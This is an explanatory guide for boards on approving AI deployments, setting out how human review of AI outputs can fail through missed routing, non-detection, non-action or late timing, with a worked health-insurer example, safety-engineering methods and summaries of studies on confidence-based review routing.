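# What a board must confirm before approving an AI deployment, including how human review can fail

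## What a board approves, and what human review is meant to do

An organisation deploys artificial intelligence (AI) when it puts an AI system to work on real cases. The system infers from the data it receives how to produce a prediction, a piece of content, a recommendation or a decision. *A Director’s Guide to AI Governance* (2026), a handbook from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, gives a similar definition. Some systems only make recommendations. For example, a model might score a loan application and leave the decision to a bank employee. Others are AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by using tools and taking actions, so the software itself might issue a refund or change a customer's record. The handbook cites a late-2025 survey of 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers in Australia, in which 90% of organisations were using AI or planning to, and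 nearly a third had at least one use for AI agents.

An AI deployment usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. An insurer that buys software to sort incoming claims is a deployer, and its board has to approve the purchase and deal with the results. AICD says the organisation that uses the system stays accountable for a risk even when that risk starts with the vendor.

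### The board's job and management's job

The board is the body with final authority to approve a deployment, usually a company's directors or the equivalent in a public organisation. Some countries seat executives and outsiders on a single board, while others place a supervisory board above a management board. The OECD intends its principles of corporate governance, which serve as an international reference, to apply to either arrangement.

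Typically, a business unit proposes the system, a senior executive sponsors it, and a committee of managers examines it before it reaches the board. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, according to AICD, one committee supports the approval of AI models and another advises on and challenges higher-risk uses, while the board holds the chief executive and the leadership team accountable for overall AI risk. Organisations with such committees can decide on routine uses below board level and keep the board's time for systems whose errors could do serious harm.

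Management also designs and runs the system. It chooses the software, draws up the workflow, and hires and trains the reviewers. The board should not make design decisions, such as what a reviewer's screen looks like. It decides what kinds of risk the organisation will accept, and how much. It also demands evidence that the proposal stays within those limits and makes sure that a named executive is accountable for the outcome. For instance, a board might accept that a claims system will sometimes send a file to the wrong department for a day, but not that it will wrongly deny urgent medical cover.

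Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find a similar division in management research. Control is the ability to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is watching over what other people do without doing it oneself. According to the research they cite, boards cannot control, monitor and oversee all at once. So a board that approves an AI system with human review is two steps removed from the system's outputs, because it oversees managers, who oversee the people reviewing those outputs.

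Naming who answers for an AI deployment matters because, when several people are primarily responsible, it is hard to say who would have to explain a failure. The same Australian survey asked which roles were primarily responsible for the safe, lawful and responsible operation of AI, and respondents could evidently name more than one. Of those respondents, 52.9% named the chief executive, 46.1% a technology or data chief, 31.8% a legal or compliance executive, 23.4% a risk executive and 21.8% the board.

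Boards are not always well placed to press for evidence. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms that were trialling or introducing AI in areas such as claims triage and loan processing. In a letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reported that many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI risk and relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. Directors in that position can very easily accept a promise that a person will check the outputs, because it sounds prudent and takes no technical knowledge to understand.

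### Review, oversight and where the person sits

Human review means that a person examines an AI output or action and has the power to change or stop it. It is one part of human oversight, the wider arrangement of people, tools and rules for supervising an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it; an employee who happens to see the outputs is not overseeing the system. Under this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

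The more familiar phrase, "human in the loop", has several meanings, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to separate traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses are used to train the next version of the model. A vendor could use the phrase truthfully in the machine-learning sense even if nobody is there to stop a wrong output from reaching the customer.

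Forms of human review differ in when the person acts. The strictest form is to review each output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist reads the scan alongside the software's findings and corrects the report if necessary before the diagnosis goes out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and says it tends to become rubber-stamping when volumes rise.

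In a looser arrangement, often called "human on the loop", a person supervises a running system and can interrupt it, but doesn't approve individual outputs. Manheim and Homewood mention medical infusion pumps, which deliver drugs within fixed limits on dose and flow while staff monitor them. This arrangement keeps most of the speed of automation, but it depends on somebody noticing trouble soon enough to intervene.

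Other checks happen afterwards, and writers call these "over the loop" or "after the loop". A clinical safety officer might study a month of scan results for signs that the software is getting worse. These checks can pick up patterns that no single case reveals, such as a higher error rate for one group of patients. They can help a person the system has already harmed only if someone can undo the harm. As Manheim and Homewood point out, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers it in time. But when a hospital discovers a missed haemorrhage a month later, it can only protect future patients.

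A board cannot always insist on prior review of everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it important to keep people involved where wrong decisions can cause significant harm, such as in finance, healthcare or policing. But it calls a human in the loop often impractical, because some systems decide too quickly or serve millions of people at once. Most real arrangements combine several kinds of oversight. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives developers the job of building the means by which an agent must pause and ask for human input. Deployers choose the combination of approval, monitoring and later review, and match it to the risk and reversibility of each action. A board cannot judge how much protection "human oversight" provides unless the board paper states which combination applies to which outputs.

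### What the person is there to achieve

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm: handover, error detection and synergy. Each is more demanding than the one before.

In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If scan-reading software stops working, for example, the radiologists read the scans unaided. They need to know enough about the situation to take over safely, but the failure is obvious.

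Detecting errors is harder because the system is still running and its wrong answers look much like its right ones. If the software marks a scan as clear when it shows a bleed, the radiologist has to notice the bleed and decide to overrule the software. Whether that works depends on how visible the error is, how well the reviewer can spot it, and whether the available remedy helps.

Synergy means that people and AI together outperform either alone. To achieve it, the radiologist must overrule the software when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, since every needless correction adds an error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists among common mistakes the assumption that any pairing of human and machine will achieve synergy. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the Boeing 737 MAX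 as an example. Boeing expected an automated system to adjust the aircraft's stabiliser while pilots dealt with subtler situations. The pilots had limited information and inadequate training, and struggled to override the system in emergencies. Two aircraft crashed.

Evidence for one of these aims does not carry over to the others. A hospital that has rehearsed a software outage knows that its radiologists can cope without the tool, but does not yet know how often they catch the tool's misses while it is working. For most proposals that rely on a person checking the outputs, error detection is the claim that needs proof, even if the business case is about synergy.

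### A reviewer on a diagram

The central problem for a board is that a process diagram with a reviewer on it shows that somebody has planned a review, but not that the review works. Manheim and Homewood say that stating there is a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and that the developer or deployer must argue, for each risk, why the chosen method is enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mostly about far larger dangers, also says that oversight should be judged by its practical effectiveness and not by the presence of a named reviewer.

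EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight. Oversight is "meaningful" when the reviewer is actively involved and improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than serving as a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. The reviewer must be able to monitor the system in substance. Oversight is "effective" when it visibly improves results by reducing harm to people and making decisions fairer, more reliable and easier to hold someone accountable for. The definitions overlap, since both require some improvement in the decisions, but "meaningful" mostly concerns the reviewer's role and "effective" mostly concerns results. A board can learn a good deal about the role from documents and interviews, but it needs measurements to learn about the results.

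Adding names to the diagram may not help either. When Gaube and colleagues tested their documentation template on a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would be unclear between two formally appointed overseers, each of whom could leave the checking to the other. They also warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This is arguably worse than having no reviewer, because everyone else becomes less careful.

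### Four things that must all happen

Take a single wrong output. Human review prevents the harm it would cause only if all of the following happen:

1. The error reaches a reviewer.
2. The reviewer recognises it as an error.
3. The reviewer acts, by changing the output or stopping the action.
4. The action comes in time.

Researchers have drawn up similar lists of what a reviewer needs. EDPS, following earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, lists a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The four requirements above instead follow the path of an error, so a director can pick one plausible mistake and ask management to trace what would happen to it. Failing any one requirement is enough to let the harm through, even if the others are met. For example, a skilled radiologist cannot catch an error in a scan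 that nobody sends her.

Reviewers may never see some errors when an organisation relies on the system to refer difficult cases to them. EDPS warns that a system may have no way to hand a case to a person, even when it registers high uncertainty. Its example is the Babylon Health symptom checker, which a British general-practice service offered to patients. In 2018 the health regulator raised concerns that the software had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

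Gaube and colleagues break recognition into three parts: whether the relevant information is available to the reviewer, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. Even a reviewer with all the necessary information on the screen can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, despite evidence that the machine is wrong.

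To intervene, a reviewer needs authority, skill and some willingness to bear the consequences. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisers had the formal power to override the algorithm, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

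Of the requirements for human review, timing is the hardest to see in a process diagram, because a box marked "human review" looks the same wherever it sits. EDPS describes a system that identifies people for arrest and search. Officers assess a suspect, realise that the system has picked out the wrong person, and release him, but their review comes too late to prevent his arrest.

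## Finding the last point at which a person can stop an AI failure

To find out whether a review comes in time, managers have to write down the failure chain, which is the sequence of events between the AI error and the harm, with the time of each. The chain includes a point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the harm or fully undo it. The intervention point, the step at which a named person can still stop or correct the error, has to come before that.

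A hypothetical health insurer wants to use an AI system on treatment claims. When a hospital asks the insurer to confirm that it will pay for a treatment, the system recommends approval or denial. Of its 10,000 monthly recommendations, 300 are wrong denials, meaning that the system recommends refusing a treatment the policy covers. Unless somebody steps in, separate software sends the denial letter 48 hours after the recommendation. Many of the treatments can wait for weeks, but some are urgent. According to the board paper, claims staff review the system's outputs.

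### Writing out the chain

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list what a well-formed failure scenario has to name: the initial hazard, the conditions that let it develop, the events that follow in causal order (including what people do), the places where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm. They have much larger dangers in mind, but the recipe suits a claims system too. One of the insurer's 300 wrong denials might run like this:

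| Step | What happens | Time after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The hospital's request arrives without the page showing that the patient has already tried a cheaper drug | Before |
| Wrong output | The system recommends denial | 0 |
| Presentation | The recommendation appears in the claims queue and also goes to the letter software | Minutes |
| Action | The denial letter leaves | 48 hours |
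| Effect on someone | The hospital cancels the patient's infusion | Day 3 |
| Point of no return | The illness causes damage that later treatment cannot repair | Day 7 |
| Discovery | The patient's doctor appeals, and the insurer finds the missing page | Day 21 |

The way to find the intervention point is to work backwards from the point of no return and ask, at each step, who sees the case and what that person can do about it. Between day 3 and day 7, a phone call to the hospital might still save the treatment, but nobody at the insurer has any reason to look at the claim. Before the letter goes out, a claims reviewer has the recommendation in the queue and can cancel it. So the intervention point is the queue, during the first 48 hours.

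The table also shows that the letter software gets the recommendation at the same time as the reviewer and doesn't need the reviewer's agreement, so the letter still goes out if the reviewer is ill that day.

The window is shorter for time-critical claims, because the 48-hour limit is set by the insurer's software and not by the patient's illness. Suppose a hospital needs approval within 24 hours to go ahead with an infusion. If no approval arrives, the hospital gives the slot to somebody else, and the patient loses the treatment a day before the letter goes out. A review at hour 30 is then too late, even though the letter has not been sent.

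The chain also depends on what causes the failure. A missing page is a bad input. The system might also meet an unfamiliar case, such as a newly approved drug. The vendor might update the model overnight and cause it to misread a billing code. An employee might misuse the system by running children's cancer claims through a tool the insurer bought for routine ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds changes in the document collections a system draws on and in the software that connects it to other tools.

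These causes make different demands on a reviewer. To catch the missing page, she has to notice that something is absent from the file. A faulty update could send her dozens of similar errors in one morning, and she would have the same 48 hours to catch them all. Management therefore needs a separate chain for each important combination of cause and harm, rather than one chain for "AI error". With AI agents, the whole sequence from cause to harm can take seconds.

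### Three methods from safety engineering

Engineers in hazardous industries already have methods for this work. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and record the causes, effects and remedies. At the insurer, one entry might cover a scanner that drops pages and another a claims queue that stops refreshing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adapts the method to AI by linking each failure to the signals that would reveal it, and includes organisational weaknesses such as unclear escalation paths. A board can use an FMEA to check whether management has thought about every component.

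An extended version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) ranks failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually by multiplying the three scores. Directors should examine the detection score closely. Suppose a wrong denial scores 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 288. If somebody changes the 8 to a 2 because "a person reviews the outputs", the product falls to 72 and the failure moves down the list, although nobody has measured whether the reviewer catches wrong denials.

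A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left should prevent the event, and those on the right should limit the damage. *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) uses a fuel tank as an example. The threat is that more petrol flows in than the tank has room for, the central event is an overflow, and the consequence is a fatal explosion. One barrier is an alarm together with an operator who responds to it.

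Manton and colleagues require a barrier that depends on a response to include the means to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. It must also be effective, independent of the other barriers and open to audit. Training and a good safety culture don't qualify as barriers because neither can stop an overflow by itself. They are safeguards, which make the operator's response more dependable. By this standard, employing "experienced clinical reviewers" is not a barrier against wrong denials, but a reviewer who compares the denial with the hospital's records and can cancel the letter in time may be one.

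The choice of event for the middle also matters. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), which summarises guidance from Britain's professional body for ergonomics, criticises analysts for often choosing an event too close in time to the harm. If the insurer put "patient misses treatment" in the middle, there would be little left to do on the right. Using "a wrong denial letter leaves the insurer" instead gives staff some chance to intervene before the patient misses treatment.

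A bow-tie is better at presenting causes than at finding them. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), which examines the loss of control over a dam's spillway gates, uses HAZOP to search systematically for deviations from normal operation and then a bow-tie to present the results to managers. The interview script in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop AI agents, has them draw a bow-tie and then describe the trade-offs each preventive control forced on their team. Directors could ask the same question, since a review step that slows down claims will probably come under pressure later.

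System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is mostly about who controls what. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to avoid, draw the people and machines that control one another, identify the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each might come about. At the insurer, the most important control action is cancelling a letter. It can go wrong if:

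- the reviewer does not cancel a wrong denial;
- the reviewer cancels a correct one;
- the cancellation comes too late;
- the reviewer puts a claim on hold but releases it before the hospital's records arrive.

STPA can find failures in which nothing breaks. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that are all working. Suppose the software sends a wrong denial letter at 48 hours, as designed, and a reviewer who takes claims in order of arrival correctly spots the error at 60 hours. The queue, the reviewer and the software all worked as intended, but the letter had already gone out. An FMEA might well have no row for this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing as a particularly difficult problem with AI, because people and AI systems can work at such different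 speeds.

The method takes effort, but perhaps less than its name suggests. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot on the reliability of the company's services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google's own estimate, made in hindsight, is that knowing from the start about the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

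Some safety researchers, including Leveson, consider a simple chain of events inadequate for explaining accidents in complex organisations. McLeod and Randle reply that analysts can draw a bow-tie without assuming anything about how a threat develops, and could build one from the accident model behind STPA. That seems right, so a one-page bow-tie is probably the most useful thing to show directors, provided that someone has already used STPA or a similar method to look for timing problems.

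### The timing condition

Whichever method management uses, the review can only prevent the harm if it meets this condition:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time from the wrong output to the point of no return*

Time to notice starts when the system produces the output, so it includes any time the case waits in a queue. Manheim and Homewood describe the failure as a speed mismatch, where harm occurs before a person can understand what is happening and react.

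Nuclear engineers do a similar calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* explains that they find the margin by taking the total time available and subtracting the time until a warning sign appears, the time to diagnose the problem and the time to carry out the response.

Suppose a denial waits 20 hours in the insurer's queue. The reviewer reads it for half an hour and suspects a missing page, the hospital takes six hours to send the page, and cancelling the letter takes ten minutes. The total is 26 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves more than 21 hours before the letter. But if the hospital needed approval within 24 hours, the same review would finish 2 hours and 40 minutes too late.

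An average review time can hide such failures. Suppose 90 of every 100 reviews take 10 hours and the other 10 take 70 hours. The average is 16 hours, a third of the time available, but one review in ten finishes after the letter has gone out. A weekend may be enough to cause this. If the system recommends a denial at six o'clock on Friday evening and reviewers return at nine on Monday morning, the letter goes out on Sunday evening before anyone can review it.

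The slow cases are also unlikely to be random. A claim takes longer when the reviewer needs a specialist's opinion or more records, and complicated claims often involve seriously ill patients. The board should therefore ask for the slowest review times in each class of claim and compare them with the shortest deadlines in that class, rather than comparing averages. It should also ask how long reviews take in bad weeks, such as the one after a public holiday.

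The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide when nuclear plants can rely on staff to act during a fire. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for safety systems that should have been independent of each other, and the NRC later required physical separation or fire barriers. When a widely used barrier material proved defective in the 1990s, some plants planned, without approval, to have staff operate equipment by hand if a fire broke out. The NRC told the industry in 2002 that this did not comply with its rules, and later published criteria for judging when such actions are acceptable.

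Under the criteria, an action is feasible if a demonstration shows that staff can complete it in the time available, and reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions and with a high success rate. NRC also wants enough spare time for people to recover from a mistake, since a demonstration can't reproduce the smoke, noise and stress of a real fire. An insurer that shows its board one experienced reviewer catching one wrong denial in an afternoon has shown that the review is feasible, but not that it is reliable. The reviewer's task is in one respect harder than the plant operator's, because a wrong denial sets off no alarm.

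If people cannot meet the deadline, the system needs another safeguard. GlobalSpec summarises an American standard for nuclear plants under which a safety analysis may count on an operator's action only if the action meets set time requirements. The standard also helps engineers determine when an action must be automatic instead. A board could adopt the same rule and count human review as a safeguard only if management has shown that it is fast enough.

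### Why the system may not hand over

Some proposals save reviewers' time by having the system pass only the difficult cases to a person. The system can do this only if engineers have built it to. EDPS gives the example of software that assesses welfare claims, which should be able to detect when income records conflict with the income a person declared, alert an official and, where necessary, transfer the case.

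In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the official US accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Her job was to take over if necessary, but EDPS notes that she was watching a television show on her phone.

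The car's design gave the safety driver very little help. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes how the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement, so it did not predict a collision. It recognised that a collision was unavoidable only about a second before impact, and then a feature that Uber's engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres held back the brakes.

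Uber also kept emergency braking disabled while the computer was driving, and relied on the operator to intervene. But the system "is not designed to alert the operator", the Californian broadcaster KQED reported from the investigators' early findings. The investigators found no faults in the self-driving system, which was operating normally.

The insurer could make the same mistake, though less dramatically. Its system cannot detect a missing page, so it may issue a confident denial without referring the case to anyone. Management should list the conditions that trigger a handover, such as an absent document or a treatment date within the next week, and check that software enforces them and that someone will be available to take the case. Manheim and Homewood point out that a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger taking over loses that protection if its operator starts using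 it to transport children.

### Review after the action has taken effect

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing and purpose. Control consists of operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight consists of policy, governance and checks after the event, and aims to detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to prevent the next one. The term "human oversight" usually covers both. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent a failure only through control. For example, an alert about unusual behaviour prevents a failure only if somebody uses it to intervene.

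At the insurer, a reviewer who cancels a letter before it is sent exercises control, while a manager who examines last month's letters provides oversight in the narrower sense. The manager might have a faulty scanner repaired or reverse a denial of physiotherapy that starts in six weeks, but she is too late to get an infusion to a patient who needed it on the third of the month.

Later checks may miss the errors. EDPS warns that when reviewers examine only a sample of decisions, mistakes in the rest can go unnoticed, and the people affected may have no immediate way to seek redress. Manheim and Homewood add that feedback sometimes masks errors, citing predictive policing as an example. The insurer could have the same problem, because some patients will never appeal a wrong denial, and their cases will look like correct denials in its records.

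### The specification a board should receive

Engineers who rely on equipment as a barrier typically write down how well it must perform. McLeod and Randle observe that bow-tie diagrams often include people as barriers too, but rarely, if ever, include the performance required of them. They argue that the approach should be useful in banking, insurance and healthcare as well as heavy industry.

Their example specification is for a crane driver who hears an overload alarm. The driver must understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. The document names who detects the problem, who decides and who acts, what information they need, and how the driver will know that the load is safe. It also bars the driver from beginning a lift if the alarm is faulty.

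A board should receive something equally concrete for each serious failure. For the insurer's time-critical claims, it might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which failure? | The system recommends denying a covered treatment that the patient needs within seven days |
| Which step? | After the recommendation, and before the letter leaves or the hospital's approval deadline passes, whichever comes first |
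| Which role? | The clinical reviewer on duty, with a named deputy, including nights and weekends |
| What does the reviewer see? | The hospital's full request, the treatment date, the system's reason and the time remaining |
| What does the reviewer check it against? | The policy wording and the patient's records, not the system's summary of them |
| How long does the reviewer have? | Four hours from the recommendation, including time in the queue |
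| What may the reviewer do? | Cancel the letter, approve the treatment and telephone the hospital, without a manager's consent |
| What happens if the reviewer does nothing? | The letter leaves at 48 hours, and the hospital may release the slot before then |

The specification also needs an owner senior enough to keep the arrangement working. McLeod and Randle say this will rarely be the person doing the task. At the insurer, it might be the head of claims. Manheim and Homewood would also include in it the conditions the method depends on, the ways it can fail and a review date. One condition for the insurer, similar to the crane driver's, could be that the system issues no recommendations on urgent claims when no clinical reviewer is on duty.

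Directors should look closely at the last row of the table. The insurer could change its software to hold each denial letter until a reviewer confirms it. For most claims, a missed review would then only delay the letter. This would not help a patient whose hospital needs an answer within 24 hours, because a delay would have the same effect as a denial.

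## How many errors human review removes

Even a review that is fast enough stops only some errors, because cases drop out at each step between the wrong output and a timely intervention. The wrong outputs that still take effect are the residual errors:

*residual errors = wrong outputs × (1 − coverage × detection rate × share acted on × share in time)*

Coverage is the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer, and the detection rate is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as wrong. Each of the last two terms is likewise a share of the cases counted in the step before.

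Suppose the health insurer sends 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly recommendations to reviewers, and that these include 70% of the 300 wrong denials. Reviewers recognise 60% of the wrong denials they see, act on 90% of the ones they recognise, and finish 95% of those interventions in time. Of the 300 wrong denials, 210 reach a reviewer, who recognises 126, acts on about 113 and stops about 108:

*300 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 192*

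Human review removes only 36% of the wrong denials, so about 192 patients a month still have a covered treatment wrongly refused. This is easy to miss because none of the four percentages looks alarming, and a board could truthfully be told that reviewers see most of the errors and nearly always act in time. Even if reviewers recognised every wrong denial they saw, 120 a month would still get through, mostly because 90 never reach a reviewer. To remove 90% of the errors, the four percentages would have to average about 97%.

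### Choosing what to review

Coverage depends on routing, the rule that decides which outputs go to a reviewer. Coverage is different from the share of all outputs reviewed. The insurer reviews 40% of its recommendations but covers 70% of its wrong denials, so its routing rule must pick out errors better than chance. The table compares other rules, keeping the last three percentages fixed and allowing six minutes for each review.

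| Routing rule | Reviews a month | Hours | Coverage | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 146 |
| A random 40% | 4,000 | 400 | 40% | 238 |
| The 1,000 most urgent claims | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 285 |
| The 4,000 least confident recommendations | 4,000 | 400 | 70% | 192 |

Reviewing everything gives full coverage, but it is expensive and still leaves 146 wrong denials, because the reviewers miss some of what they see.

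A random sample covers errors only in proportion to its size, so it is mainly useful for measuring how many there are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs, warns that checking mostly low-confidence outputs can under-represent the errors among confident ones. An insurer that uses confidence to decide which recommendations get reviewed therefore also needs to check a random sample of the rest, or it cannot know that its review covers 70% of errors.

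High-stakes routing looks poor in the table because the last column counts all wrong denials equally. If errors are spread evenly, the 1,000 urgent claims include 30 errors, and review cuts that to about 15. The 15 errors that review removes may well be the ones most worth preventing. The routing rule also uses facts such as the treatment date, which the insurer can check without relying on the AI system's assessment of its own output.

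The last rule uses the confidence figure that many AI systems can attach to each output. Sending only the outputs with the lowest figures to a person would reduce the amount of review, but it only works if the figure tends to be lower when the output is wrong.

### Whether confidence separates right from wrong

The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right outputs have confidence figures of 95, 90 and 80, and two wrong ones have 85 and 60, the right output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1. At 0.5, choosing the least confident outputs for review is no better than choosing at random, and the insurer's 4,000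 reviews would cover about 40% of the errors instead of 70%.

In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, an openly available medical AI model, to identify the tissue in more than 17,000 small images from bowel-cancer slides and state its confidence. MedGemma gave the same confidence figure for 96% of the images in the first of two collections. Its AUC was 0.499 on that collection and 0.528 on the other, where 0.5 is chance level. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model from which MedGemma was developed, reached about 0.70 with the same instructions.

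Neither model was accurate enough to use in a hospital, so the result is weak evidence about good products. But Sinhal and colleagues also got useful confidence figures from MedGemma by structuring the prompt differently. They had chosen the original prompt for its accuracy, without looking at confidence. A vendor who tunes a product this way could disable its confidence-based routing without noticing.

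A single AUC can also hide the errors that matter most here, those made with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, compared ways to choose 20% of answers for review. Rules that used only the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the confidently wrong answers, while random selection would catch about 20%. Rules that used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, caught 26% to 40%, which still left most of these errors unreviewed.

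Confidence routing can work well. *VERDI* (2026) describes a method for estimating how far to trust an AI model that judges other models' outputs. On three sets of judgements, the method flagged 17% to 23% for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors, at thresholds chosen to best separate right judgements from wrong ones. With similar results, the insurer could halve its reviews and keep its coverage. Whether confidence routing helps depends on the system and the task, so management has to measure it on the ones in question.

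### The Checking Problem

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much output people would have to check in six document tasks from regulated finance: extracting fixed details from fund terms, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, sorting clients into regulatory categories, summarising filings and comparing terms across filings. Ahuja ran each task on four model families in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations, and repeated each configuration three times.

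In the plain set-up, the tool just did the task. In the governed set-up, it also had to cite its source for each element, state how confident it was, and decline to answer where the document didn't support an answer. The verified set-up added a second pass in which the tool checked its output against the source and corrected it.

Ahuja then judged every configuration against two bars. To pass the demonstration bar, a tool had to get one case entirely right once, which is roughly what a committee sees at a vendor's presentation. The production bar had four requirements:

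- at least 99% of elements correct across all cases and repeats;
- the same output each time for the same input;
- at least 95% of cited passages actually present in the source;
- an AUC of at least 0.70 for the stated confidence.

Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration bar, but only 32 passed the production bar. Inaccuracy was the most common problem, contributing to 22 of the 25 failures among configurations that had passed the demonstration bar. The other three failed solely because they gave different answers to the same input, which a single demonstration could not reveal. Average scores could also be misleading, because one model got 93% of elements right overall but only 32% when reconciling balances.

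To estimate the review burden, Ahuja supposed that a person checks the elements with the lowest confidence first and stops once the expected errors among the rest are no more than 1% of all elements. Ahuja chose the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The separate test matters because a stopping point looks better on the cases used to choose it than it will on new ones.

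| Set-up | Share needing review | Share with hindsight | 1% limit held on unseen cases | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 configurations | No confidence stated |
| Governed | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 0.63 |
| Verified | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 0.65 |

Reviewers had to check all of the plain tools' output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Asking for citations and confidence figures roughly halved the review work. The second pass reduced it a little further, but took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain set-up and did not detectably improve accuracy.

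Both the verified and the governed set-ups sometimes let through more errors than the limit allowed. Ahuja describes only the verified set-up as failing to hold the limit, but the paper's results show that the governed set-up also broke it in three of 20 configurations. On average, the verified tools reviewed less than they would have needed to with hindsight, presumably because some of them stopped too early. A manager who uses the 49% and 44% figures to promise to halve the review work should add that the error limit was broken in about one configuration in six.

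Ahuja also warns that estimates made with hindsight understate the burden by a factor of about 2.7. That ratio fits the plain tools, where the hindsight estimate was 38% against 100%, but the gap was much smaller for the governed tools, at 40% against 49%.

The results also call for caution because the two bars reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and the sample is small. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which were cleaner than real ones. On the two tasks with real filings, no configuration passed the production bar, and for summaries the average AUC was 0.52. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed that the result looked implausible.

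The largest gap for a board is that no human reviewers took part. The calculation in effect treats every error that a person looks at as caught. The plain tools got 96.2% of elements right and 3.8% wrong. If reviewers checked everything but recognised only 60% of the errors, as reviewers at the insurer did, about 1.5% of all elements would still be wrong, which is above the 1% limit.

### The same rule can send very different numbers to review

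A small change to a model's setup can also alter the routing without much effect on accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics using eight configurations. These differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their agreement with human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

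Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, sending an output to a person if its score, a probability taken from the model, was below 0.99. The share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs for review, and accuracy among the rest rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. These figures imply that the rule flagged about 65% of the errors. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest rose from 68.5% to 68.7%, which implies that it flagged less than 2% of the errors. An organisation could add that instruction to improve its records of the model's reasoning and lose nearly all of its review, even though its written policy still required "human review of uncertain outputs".

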